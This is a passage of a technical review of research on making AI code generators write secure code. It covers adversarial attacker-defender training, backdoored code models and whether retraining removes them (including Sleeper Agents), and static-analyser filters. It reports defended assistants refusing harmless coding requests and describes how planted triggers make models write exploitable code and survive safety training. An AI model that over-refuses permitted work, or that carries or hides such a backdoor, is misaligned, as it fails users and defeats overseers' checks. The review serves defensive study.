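| Circuit breaker | 68 | 58 | 37 | 4 | 30 |
| Deliberative alignment | 2 | 0 | 13 | 16 | 17 |

The guardrail and the circuit breaker refused harmless requests almost as often as risky ones. The circuit breaker also refused most editing tasks, which helps explain its low score of 4% on them. In one harmless request that it refused, Xu and colleagues found that it was reacting to ordinary words such as "CSV" and "conversion", so it had learned to recognise types of coding task rather than to write safer code.

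Deliberative alignment kept the attack success rate below 18% while refusing almost no requests. But the defence succeeded only 50–60% of the time on prompts that the researchers had selected because the undefended model always wrote insecure code for them.

A competing team's assistant also refused too often. In a practice round, it rejected 51 of 122 harmless prompts that came after a refusal. The first contest's rules gave defenders a reason to avoid making their assistants less useful, but none to make them more useful than the original model. In its *Call for Proposals* for the second contest, Amazon promises to rank defenders on improvements in usefulness as well as security.

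### Whether the tournaments made the models safer

The defenders' average overall score rose from 48 to 60 to 69 over the three tournaments, and Sahai and colleagues conclude that the defenders became consistently safer with each one. But the average share of conversations that the defenders won fell from 68.8% to 67.3% before rising to 73.2%, so most of the improvement in the score came from usefulness, which rose from 90% to 98%.

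Between the first and third tournaments, the number of conversations in which an assistant helped with a malicious request fell from 587 to 178 out of 5,000, while the number with insecure code rose from 967 to 1,378 and then fell to 1,039. The defences against insecure code may still have improved, since the attackers were improving too and increasingly concentrated on such code. The organisers think that insecure code is also harder to prevent, because a safe program and an unsafe one may differ only slightly.

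Rankings changed a lot between tournaments, which Sahai and colleagues attribute to defenders training on the attacks that had beaten them. Attacks that worked more often gave defenders more examples to train on for the next round. Conversations from a contest like this can also help models outside it. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, 2026) reports that fine-tuning an open model on 19,683 such conversations improved its secure code generation by 18.47% on CyberSecEval, though CyberSecEval doesn't test whether the code works.

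## Training against an attacker that adapts: Peer Pressure and Code-A1

In the Nova challenge, people revised the attacking bots between tournaments, so the defenders faced new attacks only a few times. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automated this cycle by training attacking and defending models together for 1,000 rounds, with both sides changing throughout. Unlike PurpCode's training, this is adversarial training in the strict sense.

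The defender in *Peer Pressure* is a code reviewer that reads a proposed change to a program and judges whether the change introduces a security flaw. A second version explores a whole project and reports where the flaw is. Neither version writes or repairs code, so the experiments test whether this training produces a better checker, not whether it makes a model write safer code. A better checker helps only if a person or another model then fixes the flaws it reports.

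### What each side earns

Each round starts with a real web application and a code change that already completes some task, such as adding a filter to a list. The attacker edits that change. In 70% of rounds it must hide one weakness of a given class in the code, and in the rest it must make a harmless edit of similar size. Because the attacker writes both kinds of edit, the defender can't succeed just by recognising the attacker's style.

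A program then tests the result in an isolated container. The patch must apply, build, pass the application's tests and still do the task. A prepared exploit must succeed against a patch meant to be insecure, and every exploit must fail against one meant to be harmless. The attacker gets no reward unless its patch passes all these checks. Its reward is then higher when the defenders gave the correct verdict a lower probability. If four defenders gave it an average probability of 0.3, the reward is 0.7. The attacker can therefore gain reward by hiding a flaw well or by making a harmless edit that causes false alarms, but not by breaking the program.

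The defender's reward is highest for confident, correct verdicts and includes a penalty for false alarms. It also gives insecure and harmless patches equal total weight, so a defender that flags everything scores poorly.

The researchers used the same kind of test to choose where the attacker could work. Before training, they weakened selected places in copies of the applications and kept only those where the exploit worked on the weakened version and failed on the original. The smaller of two training sets has 60 such places in Grimoire, a bookmark manager, and covers seven weakness classes.

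A static analyser would have been less reliable than the exploits. On 600 patches, it flagged 35 that the exploits couldn't attack and missed 19 that they could. Using it to reward the attacker could have encouraged code that only looks dangerous. The exploits also miss some weaknesses, since each confirms only one class. The researchers checked 60 supposedly harmless patches by hand and found two that arguably weakened security in ways no exploit covered.

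Once the attacker had learned the format, about 70% of its patches passed every check. This pass rate is the study's only measure of preserved function. The defender has no code to break, so its drawback is false alarms.

### Why there are several models on each side

With one attacker and one defender, the attacker tends to settle on a single way of hiding flaws, and then both sides stop learning. Pahwa and colleagues therefore trained four attackers and four defenders, each a small set of extra weights on a shared base model. Every 50 rounds, they replaced the weakest model on each side with one made by copying and altering stronger ones. They judged models by their results and by how much their behaviour differed from the others'. Without this replacement and the pressure to differ, five in 12 training runs collapsed, compared with one in 12 when both were used.

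Having several models also makes the rewards easier to interpret. Some flaws are easy for any model to hide, so a high reward may be a poor measure of skill. Two attackers therefore receive the same task against the same defenders, and training credits each with the difference between its reward and the other's. If their rewards are 0.7 and 0.4, the credits are +0.3 and −0.3. When the researchers compared rewards across different tasks instead, the final defender's accuracy on unfamiliar applications was 2.3 percentage points lower.

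### A rising reward can mean a stalled attacker

A defender's reward depends on the attacker as well as on the defender's own ability. Pahwa and colleagues found that the reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so the defender's progress can't be judged from the reward alone.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker has ten ways to hide a flaw, and the defender catches half the attempts of each kind. If the attacker keeps using only two of them, the defender may learn to catch 90% of those and still only 50% of the others. The defender's success rate in training rises from 50% to 90%, but it would be 58% against an attacker that used all ten equally. If the attacker instead keeps inventing new methods, the defender might learn to catch 80% of attempts using the original ten but only half of those using the newest. Its success rate in training would stay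 at 50%, because the attacker would be using the newest methods, even though the defender had improved much more than in the first case.

When both sides keep changing, progress is easier to measure against a fixed opponent. The defender's accuracy against the attacker from the start of training rose from 62% to 89%, while current attackers continued to get about 14% of their attempts past current defenders, with no clear trend. The defender also caught 94.2% of the patches that had fooled its earlier versions, which suggests that the two sides were not just forgetting and rediscovering old methods.

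### Comparison with static training

The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of insecure patches flagged and the percentage of harmless patches passed. Guessing scores 50%. All the defenders except Claude use the same base model with 7 billion parameters.

| Defender | Training application | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.4 | 55.9 |
| Security fine-tuning only | 74.0 | 59.3 |
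| Trained against a frozen attacker | – | 60.8 |
| One attacker and one defender, both adapting | 81.0 | 61.4 |
| Four on each side, all adapting | 87.0 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extra training | 68.4 | 58.9 |

The full method beat static fine-tuning by 13 points on the training application and 5.5 on the others. But the statically fine-tuned model was only the starting point for the other trained defenders, which were then trained further. It had learned from public datasets, mostly of single functions, whereas the later training used verified patches to a web application, much like the test. The 5.5-point gain therefore reflects both the adapting attacker and the additional, more relevant training.

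The frozen attacker is a better control. The defender reached 60.8% against it, so 4.0 points of the 5.5-point gain depended on an opponent that changed. The remaining 1.5 points contradict the paper's conclusion that the gain "vanishes" against a frozen opponent. The defender scored only 0.6 points higher against a single adapting attacker than against the frozen one, which suggests that adaptation helps mainly when something keeps the attacks varied. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report a similar pattern for prompt injection, in which attackers try to take control of an agent by planting text in what it reads. Defenders became more robust against a learning attacker than against a frozen one, and attackers facing a single defender often narrowed to a few strategies.

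Pahwa and colleagues also tested the defender on patches by an attacker it had not trained against, taken from a separate training run. It scored 62.3%, which is better than guessing. The result doesn't show that adversarial training helped, because the 59.3% score for static fine-tuning comes from different patches, and the researchers warn against comparing the two.

Even the best score is modest for a team reviewing real code. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless patches, the defender caught 53.0% of the insecure ones in unseen applications, compared with 42.4% after fine-tuning alone. Balanced accuracy at that threshold is 71.5%, above the 64.8% in the table, so the default threshold seems poorly chosen for unfamiliar code. If one patch in 20 were insecure, only about 22% of the warnings at the 10% setting would be correct.

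Some of the defender's skill may also be shallow, because a simple classifier that only counted visible features, such as added and removed conditions, scored 57.9%. But the defender judged both the insecure and the harmless patch correctly in 41.0% of pairs, compared with 11.8% for the classifier, so it had learned more than those features.

### New applications, but perhaps not new weaknesses

Grimoire is written in TypeScript and the unseen applications are in Go, PHP and Elixir, so the gains carried over to unfamiliar projects and languages. However, the test covered only three weakness classes, and the defender had trained on all three. The defender scored 68.0% on path traversal, 64.7% on cross-site scripting and 61.7% on missing authorisation, where a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to do something.

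Adding six applications and five classes to the training set raised the average from 64.8% to 67.6%. Most of the gain was in missing authorisation, which rose to 69.0%. One of the added classes was closely related to it, so the improvement seems to come from more relevant examples rather than a general sense of what is unsafe.

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, based on published vulnerabilities in 23 open-source projects. An agent receives a vulnerability's title and description and must find where an attacker's input enters the program and where the unsafe operation happens, each to within five lines. The second version of the defender, built on a model with 9 billion parameters and trained on the larger set, located 23 of 172 vulnerabilities. The same model located 10 after fine-tuning alone and 7 without training. On the 31 hardest cases, the defender found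 one, while the best agent Ji and colleagues tested found seven.

Correctly locating twice as many flaws is a real improvement, but the defender still missed 87% of them, even though it had been given their descriptions. We also can't tell from this test whether the training helps with new classes of weakness, because Pahwa and colleagues don't break the results down by class. Their method limits what the defender can learn from the attacker, because every class needs an exploit written in advance and the attacker learns only new ways to hide known weaknesses.

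### Code-A1: a tester against a coder

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that writes the code, but only to make the code correct. This model writes Python functions and gets a higher reward when they pass tests. A second model reads each function, writes tests for it, and gets a higher reward when the function fails them.

A single model could write both the code and the tests, but training would encourage it to write easy tests for its own code, because the reward for passing would offset the penalty for weak testing. Earlier systems prevented this by hiding the code from the test writer, which limited it to generic tests. With separate models, the tester gets no reward for easy tests and can safely read the code. Wang and colleagues argue that a single model that could see its own code might write easy tests, but they didn't train one to measure this. *ACE* (2026)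 instead uses one model that alternates between writing solutions and writing inputs to break them.

The tester could also cheat by writing tests that no correct program would pass. Each test includes a function call and the expected answer, so the researchers first run the call on a reference solution. They discard the test if the call crashes or repeats another test. If only the expected answer is wrong, they correct it and keep the test, but the tester loses credit. Half of the tester's reward depends on writing valid tests and half on making them difficult. Training became unstable when the reward depended only on difficulty, and the tests became trivial when it depended only on validity.

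Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that the code model has failed, and reuses each test until the model passes it. This stops the model from fixing one bug and later reintroducing it.

The table gives the average score on three sets of Python problems, in per cent, for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Parameters | Base | Fixed human-written tests | One model, code hidden from tester | Code-A1 |
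|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion | 60.8 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 |
| 7 billion | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but it beat fixed tests by no more than about a point, and the paper gives no margins of error. Ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed tests accounts for more than 80% of the improvement over each base model. An adapting tester can also do worse than fixed tests. The smallest model fell below its fixed-test result when trained without the Mistake Book (55.8%) and when the tester couldn't see the code (55.0%).

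Wang and colleagues then trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of tests saved from a fully trained tester. It scored 56.75%, compared with 56.95% with the full method and 56.23% with human-written tests. So most of the small gain came from better tests rather than from an opponent that kept changing during training.

*Peer Pressure* has no equivalent experiment. Its frozen attacker came from the start of training, before the attacker had learned to hide flaws well. A new defender trained on saved patches from the finished attackers might recover much of the four-point loss. If it did, the main use of an adaptive attacker would be to produce a good fixed dataset, which would be easier to share and reuse.

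Code-A1's three benchmarks check only whether functions return the right answers, not whether the code is secure, and the "vulnerabilities" in the paper are ordinary bugs. In the paper's main example, a function that finds three numbers with a given sum returned the same triplet more than once, and the tester learned to expose this with lists full of repeated numbers.

Extending the method to security would take more than telling the tester to look for attacks. The reference solution determines which answers are correct, so if it contained an SQL injection flaw, a test that used a malicious name as input could require the new code to behave just as unsafely. The tests are also single-line checks of what a function returns, whereas many exploits need a running server, a database or several requests in sequence.

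## Retraining a model whose training data was poisoned

An attacker who can tamper with a code model's training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code when a particular cue appears. The attacker then doesn't have to search for requests that make the finished model fail. The victim may be a developer who trains on public code that the attacker has altered, or one who downloads an already poisoned model. Either developer would want further training to remove the backdoor, even without knowing the cue.

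Ordinary evaluation is unlikely to reveal the problem, because test prompts seldom contain the cue. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such models as behaving normally under almost all conditions. Suppose a model writes insecure code for 30% of ordinary requests and 90% of requests with the cue. If one test request in a thousand contains the cue, the measured rate rises from 30% to 30.06%. Functional tests don't help either, because a query with an SQL injection flaw still returns the right record for ordinary input. A reviewer who notices the flaw has little reason to suspect an attacker, because models write the same flaws by accident.

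Further training has a similar limitation. If no training example contains the cue, the model never gives the planted answer during training, so nothing directly discourages it. Training on other examples may still affect the backdoor, but only as a side effect.

### Small additions to a frozen model

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, measured this side effect. Parameter-efficient methods train a small number of new parameters and leave the model's original weights unchanged. LoRA, for example, adds a correction to a large table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. It builds the correction by multiplying two much thinner tables:

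$$W' = W + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. QLoRA does the same on a compressed copy of the model, and (IA)³ multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned factors. Prefix tuning trains a prefix like SVEN's, but with an ordinary training loss. Prompt tuning adds learned vectors only at the input, before the words of each request. P-tuning is similar, but a small extra network produces the vectors. SVEN was the seventh method.

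The training data was 140,668 Python files that the researchers had checked with the analysers Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk. Three security experts reviewed and repaired 17,907 of these files in three weeks. If they divided the work and kept to a five-day week, each handled about 400 files a day, so the review can't have been very thorough.

The researchers first tested eight unpoisoned models on 81 prompts that often lead to insecure code. Prompt tuning did best on seven of them. For the largest, CodeGen2 16B, it raised the share of programs that compiled and passed the security check from 67.3% to 80.9%. The paper's breakdown by temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, should cover the same programs, but its figures average 62.3% before tuning and 71.4% after, a gain of nine points instead of nearly 14. HumanEval scores rose slightly. The researchers did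 not run functional tests on the programs from the security prompts, so the share that were both secure and correct is unknown.

### What 36 prompts can establish

Lee and colleagues planted backdoors in CodeGen 6B and then applied each method. The poisoned model solved 26.0% of HumanEval problems on a single attempt, the same as the original, so this standard test did not reveal the attack. The researchers also used nine prompts with a cue for each of four weakness classes. One class, CWE-502, is unsafe deserialisation, where a program opens stored data that can run hidden commands. The table shows how many outputs contained the flaw.

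| Method | Path traversal (of 9) | Cross-site scripting (of 9) | SQL injection (of 9) | Unsafe deserialisation (of 9) | Total (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| LoRA | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| QLoRA | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Prefix tuning | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Prompt tuning | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| P-tuning | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| (IA)³ | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
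| SVEN | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

After prompt tuning, no flaws appeared in the cross-site scripting and deserialisation tests. Three outputs still had path traversal flaws, and SQL injection flaws rose from three to four. According to the paper's list of contributions, prefix tuning also eliminated cross-site scripting and deserialisation flaws, but one deserialisation flaw remained after prefix tuning.

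Nine prompts are too few to show that a flaw has gone. A model that still wrote it a quarter of the time would produce nine clean outputs in about 8% of tests, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate of up to about a third. SQL injection increased by only one program, which is too small a change to interpret by itself. The overall fall from 19 to 7 is unlikely to be chance if the prompts are independent, but even then the true reduction could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percentage points. The test can't show which of the better methods is best.

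Lee and colleagues report that, on ordinary prompts, fine-tuning cut SQL and command injection by about 92% but barely helped with path traversal. Oddly, prompt tuning the poisoned model halved path traversal but didn't reduce SQL injection at all. Planted flaws may respond differently from accidental ones, but with so few prompts the reversal could easily be noise.

It is also unclear how many of the 19 flaws came from the poisoning, because Lee and colleagues didn't run the unpoisoned model on these prompts or report results with the cue removed. On the 81 other prompts, 35% of the unpoisoned CodeGen 6B's compiled programs were insecure, and prompt tuning lowered this to 22%. So some of the 19 may have been ordinary mistakes, and some of the improvement may be a general effect of training on safer code. The poisoning results also don't show how many of the 36 programs compiled or worked,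 so a program that left out the risky step could count as a success.

None of the seven methods changes the poisoned weights. Removing the vectors learned through prompt tuning would restore the poisoned model exactly, so prompt tuning at best suppresses the planted behaviour.

### *Sleeper Agents* and ordinary safety training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive retraining is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained backdoors into two kinds of model. One kind normally wrote secure code, but wrote exploitable code when the prompt contained a cue. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the cue increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. The other kind answered normally until a different cue made it repeat a hostile phrase.

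Hubinger and colleagues then applied the kinds of training developers use to make models helpful and harmless. Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour reliably removed the planted behaviour.

The adversarial-training result comes from the models that produced the hostile phrase, not those that wrote insecure code. The researchers automatically searched for prompts that made a model misbehave and penalised the bad answers. This made the models better at recognising the real cue. Prompts that resembled the cue no longer triggered the bad behaviour, but the cue itself still did. A developer who knew only the prompts from the search would have thought the training had worked.

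*Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor intact, but how often this happens is much less certain. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an independent replication that trained the hostile phrase into five versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four of the five, but made them noticeably worse at other tasks.

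When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the hostile phrase disappeared early and came back as the same training continued. A single test straight after retraining could therefore be misleading, and Lee and colleagues report no test after further training. The replication also found that backdoors in three models built by other people were easy to remove. It contradicted *Sleeper Agents* on one of the factors that make a backdoor durable, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the method used to plant the backdoor.

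### Removing a backdoor without knowing its cue

In several newer methods, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known cue, then trains the model to ignore that cue. If both backdoors depend on similar processes inside the model, removing the known one should weaken the unknown one.

Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested this approach on insecure code, with a backdoor modelled on the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Their method changes how the model represents a request internally, whereas most safety training adjusts the answer directly. They train the middle layers so that a request with the defender's cue leads to the same answer as one without it. They then train the early layers to find another internal representation that brings the insecure code back, and repeat both steps until backdoors set aside for testing stop working. This is adversarial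 training in the strict sense, with the model's early layers acting as the attacker.

The full method, which includes a search for new representations, cut the share of insecure code written by Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, by 73 percentage points, to about the level of a model without a backdoor. Without the search, the share fell by only 4.9 points. Circuit breakers reduced it by 11.6 points and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 6.8, compared with 0.9 for the full method. The full method also reduced insecure code in JavaScript, which the defender's training data didn't include. However, coding ability was measured by how well the model predicted ordinary code, and a model can do that well and still write programs that fail their tests.

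Easley and Farquhar also found that ordinary safety training can undo this backdoor unless the attacker has taken extra steps to hide it, which may help explain why studies disagree about how durable backdoors are. Their test of circuit breakers on the hostile phrase shows that oracles can be misleading. The automatic evaluation seemed to show that the backdoor no longer worked properly, but when they read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hostility in different words.

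Two other studies support the idea of planting a second backdoor and removing it, though neither tested insecure code. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it should refuse. For three types of cue, the backdoor worked on 84%, 93% and 78% of test requests. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safe answers lowered these rates to 58%, 88% and 24%. Planting and removing a known backdoor instead lowered them to 1%, 7% and 2%, with no loss of general usefulness.

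That method requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. Adding a known backdoor that makes the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that makes it answer harmful requests. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that this was less of an obstacle in agents that use tools. Their known and unknown backdoors triggered different actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Adding the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. After the researchers also trained the model to ignore the known cue, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs, though traces of the original cue remained in the model's internal signals. The defender of a code model can more easily guess that the attacker wants insecure code, but may still have to guess which weaknesses to include.

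A developer could also scan a model before deciding whether to retrain it. Microsoft built a scanner that looks for fragments of poisoned training data that the model has memorised, then checks which of them disrupt the model's normal processing. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the cue or the planted behaviour. It works best when the cue always produces the same response, and Microsoft says backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because their output varies.

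### Planted flaws and accidental ones

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far, so these results may be weak evidence about flaws that models learn by accident. Hubinger and colleagues addressed this by asking only whether current safety training would remove such behaviour if a model had acquired it. They didn't claim that the behaviour was likely to arise without anyone planting it.

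This answer is sufficient when the concern is an attacker, because the threat is then deliberate planting. It is weaker for accidental flaws. Most of those appear on ordinary requests, so developers can measure them and train against them directly, even if ordinary rewording weakens the results somewhat. If a hidden behaviour survives training that never brings it out, that is poor evidence that these visible flaws will survive too.

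Some accidental behaviour does depend on cues, though. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of ordinary words, of the kind programmers use as names, that changed the answers of normally trained code models. They found such combinations in every model they studied, and traced some to words that happened to occur with a particular answer in the training data. The effect was weaker than with planted backdoors. When three small models had to spot defective code, the combinations changed between 6% and 68% of the answers.

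Defences designed for planted backdoors didn't transfer consistently. One raised the rate for the CodeBERT model from 38% to 47%. Unlearning, which trains the model to give the right answer when the cue is present, reduced the average rate for the three models from 37% to about 3%. But it works only on cues that a search has already found. Chen and colleagues also tested these defences only on finding defects in code and on searching, summarising and repairing it, not on writing new programs.

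## Static analysers as filters: CodeShield and GitHub Copilot

A filter that checks finished code does not need access to the model's weights, and it works the same way whether a flaw came from ordinary training data, a planted backdoor or insecure code elsewhere in the project. Meta offers one called CodeShield, and GitHub runs one on code written by its Copilot agent. Both rely heavily on static analysers, so their limits come largely from how these analysers search for flaws.

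### Matching a pattern and tracing data

Suppose a model writes this version of the database lookup:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The simplest analysers search the text with regular expressions, which describe sequences of characters. A rule might look for `execute(` followed by a quotation mark and a plus sign on the same line. It would catch the flaw if the program joined the strings inside the call, but it misses the flaw here because the program joins them one line earlier. It would also flag a call that joins two fixed strings, which is harmless because no visitor can change them.

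Semgrep can match the structure of the code instead of its characters, so spacing and variable names make no difference. A structural rule that looks for a variable joined to a string that later reaches `execute` would catch the example. But a rule that checks only for that pattern will also flag a program where `name` comes from a list the programmer wrote.

To tell these cases apart, an analyser has to trace where the data came from. Semgrep has some rules that do this, and it is CodeQL's main strength. CodeQL turns the source code into a database and runs queries on it. A query for SQL injection lists sources, where outside data enters the program, and sinks, where that data would be dangerous. It handles the example in three steps:

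1. `request.args` is a source, so CodeQL marks `name` as untrusted.
2. `query` contains `name`, so it becomes untrusted too.
3. The first argument of `execute` is a sink, and `query` reaches it, so CodeQL reports an SQL injection.

In the parameterised version, `name` goes into the second argument, which is not a sink, so the analyser gives no warning. The query can also list operations that make data safe, such as converting it to a whole number.

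The analyser loses the trace if it misses a single step. The data may pass through a library that the query doesn't cover, or through code that is hard to follow, like the error handling that CodeQL couldn't follow in one of SVEN's programs. Generated code also often comes in fragments. If the model wrote only a function that takes `name` as an argument, the code contains no source, so the analyser has to either treat every caller's input as safe or warn about every such function.

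### CodeShield

Meta released CodeShield in April 2024 with its Llama 3 models. According to Meta's documentation, CodeShield uses regular expressions and Semgrep rules, and covers eight programming languages and more than 50 weakness classes. A first scan takes less than 100 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, CodeShield runs a fuller analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's own products, about 90% of inputs need only the first scan, and the total delay for these is usually under 70 milliseconds.

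Few users would notice that delay. But code that passes the first scan never reaches the second, so CodeShield can only catch flaws with signs that a quick scan can detect.

In Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial*, CodeShield allows an answer containing a harmless mathematical function and blocks one that stores passwords using MD5, an outdated hash function. For the blocked answer, it also returns the weakness class, severity and line number. It reports three unsafe calls, although all three warnings concern the same line. The blocking is configurable, according to the package's description on PyPI, the public index of Python software.

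The figures usually given for CodeShield's accuracy, 96% precision and 79% recall, come from *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. They measure the benchmark's Insecure Code Detector, which CodeShield uses and which had 189 rules at the time. The researchers labelled 50 model-written programs per language by hand and compared their labels with the detector's.

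The recall figure is probably too high for code in general. To create the benchmark's tasks, Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector on open-source code and asked models to write code similar to what it flagged. The resulting programs were therefore likely to contain flaws that the detector already had rules for. The detector also looks for insecure practices, not specific vulnerabilities, so a correct warning doesn't always mean an attacker could exploit the program.

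Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, still quoted these figures as CodeShield's own in June 2026. piwheels' *codeshield* (2024) lists only two releases of the separate CodeShield package, on consecutive days in April 2024. Meta now includes the scanner in LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safeguards for AI agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses these safeguards in production.

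### The checks on Copilot's code

CodeShield can block an answer, while GitHub gives Copilot's cloud agent a chance to repair its code. The agent works on a task inside a project and submits the result as a pull request, a set of changes that people can review before adding them. In October 2025, GitHub introduced automatic checks that run on this code before the agent finishes the pull request (*Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025).

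| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| CodeQL | Security flaws in the new code |
| GitHub Advisory Database | New dependencies that are known malware or have vulnerabilities rated high or critical |
| Secret scanning | Passwords, API keys and other secrets left in the code |
| Copilot code review | Problems that a separate AI review finds |

GitHub says the agent tries to fix anything a check finds, but doesn't say that an unresolved finding stops the pull request. A session log records the analysis and what the agent did in response. The last safeguard is review by another person, because the agent can't approve or merge its own work and the person who requested it can't give the required approval.

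The checks cost nothing extra and are on by default. Project administrators have been able to switch off individual checks since March 2026, and GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) gives slow CodeQL analysis as a possible reason to do so. In April GitHub began running the checks in parallel, which cut their running time by 20%, according to *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026). In June it extended the CodeQL, dependency and secret checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

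GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) credits the checks with preventing "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many pull requests the checks covered, how many warnings were false and how many flaws got through. It also combines insecure code with leaked passwords, which are usually much easier for a scanner to recognise.

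### How far the analysers match human reviewers

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, independent researchers Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two of the underlying analysers with human judgement on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o wrote the programs, ten for each of 108 tasks, and criticised and revised its own code before submitting it. One reviewer read all of them and a second read one per task. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly.

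The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, while Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL passed 80%. Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers', but Firouzi and Ghafari report that its verdicts on individual programs matched theirs only 65% of the time, and CodeQL's only 61%.

The totals can agree because the two kinds of error cancel out. If *M* is the number of insecure programs an analyser misses and *A* is the number of false alarms, then

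$$\text{flagged}-\text{insecure}=A-M,\qquad \text{wrong verdicts}=A+M$$

The published recall and precision (54% and 52% for Semgrep, 34% and 67% for CodeQL) give these approximate numbers of programs:

| Human verdict and result | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure, flagged | 230 | 140 |
| Insecure, missed | 190 | 280 |
| Secure, wrongly flagged | 210 | 70 |
| Secure, passed | 450 | 590 |

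Semgrep's total is off by only 20 programs, but about 400 of its verdicts are wrong.

The paper also contains a mistake, because these numbers don't match the agreement rates it reports. They imply that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers 68% of the time and Semgrep 63%, which reverses the reported order. The reported and implied rates for CodeQL differ by seven points, too much to be explained by rounding. The recall and precision are probably right, since they fit the share of programs that each analyser passed. Agreement is a poor measure here anyway, because a check that passed every program would agree with the reviewers 61% of the time.

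A filter should be judged mainly by how much of the code it lets through is insecure. Before filtering, 39% of the programs were insecure. Removing everything CodeQL flagged would lower that share to about 32%, and removing everything Semgrep flagged would lower it to about 30%. A filter with CodeShield's published accuracy would lower it to 12%. Semgrep would also block nearly a third of the secure programs, compared with about a tenth for CodeQL. Running both would help little, because Semgrep also found most of the flaws that CodeQL found. Together they would catch about 58% of the insecure programs.

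The test may be somewhat unfair to the analysers. The reviewers looked only for the weakness class that each task targeted, so some apparent false alarms may have been real flaws of another class. GPT-4o's self-criticism may also have removed the more obvious flaws and left the subtle ones. Neither analyser flagged one program that was supposed to redirect a website's visitors only to addresses on the site's own domain. The code compared the address with a text pattern but never properly checked which site the address led to.

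### When the rules fit the flaws

CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Model editing directly changes a small part of a model's weights, and the researchers used CodeQL to measure whether this made the model's code safer. To check the measurement, they read 20 programs that CodeQL had flagged and 20 that it had passed, and found that it was right about 37 of the 40.

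The one false alarm was for a program that wrote a number into a block of memory without checking the number's length, although the number could never be long enough to overflow the block. The cases CodeQL missed were programs that requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded.

This result doesn't contradict Firouzi and Ghafari's, because the study used 41 CodeQL rules matched to the weaknesses in its scenarios, 12 of them written for particular scenarios in earlier benchmarks. People had already inspected those rules and found two errors, which the CodeQL developers fixed. A filter in a real product can't be tuned this way, since nobody knows in advance which flaw the next program will contain. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), which studies feeding warnings back to the model, likewise measured recall of 80% to 94% on tasks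 chosen because analysers flag their solutions. But it concludes that analysers detect only a small part of the insecurity in generated code.

The sample also makes CodeQL's recall look higher than it was. The study reports 90.5%, or 19 of the 21 insecure programs in the sample. But CodeQL had flagged half the programs in the sample, compared with only about 30% of the code that the unedited models wrote for the main security test. If its error rates for flagged and unflagged programs stayed the same, its recall on that code would be about 80%. It could be as low as 55%, because the sample included only 20 unflagged programs. Even that is well above the 34% in Firouzi and Ghafari's review, or the two out of 21 that Dai and colleagues found, so matching the rules to the flaws evidently helps a lot.

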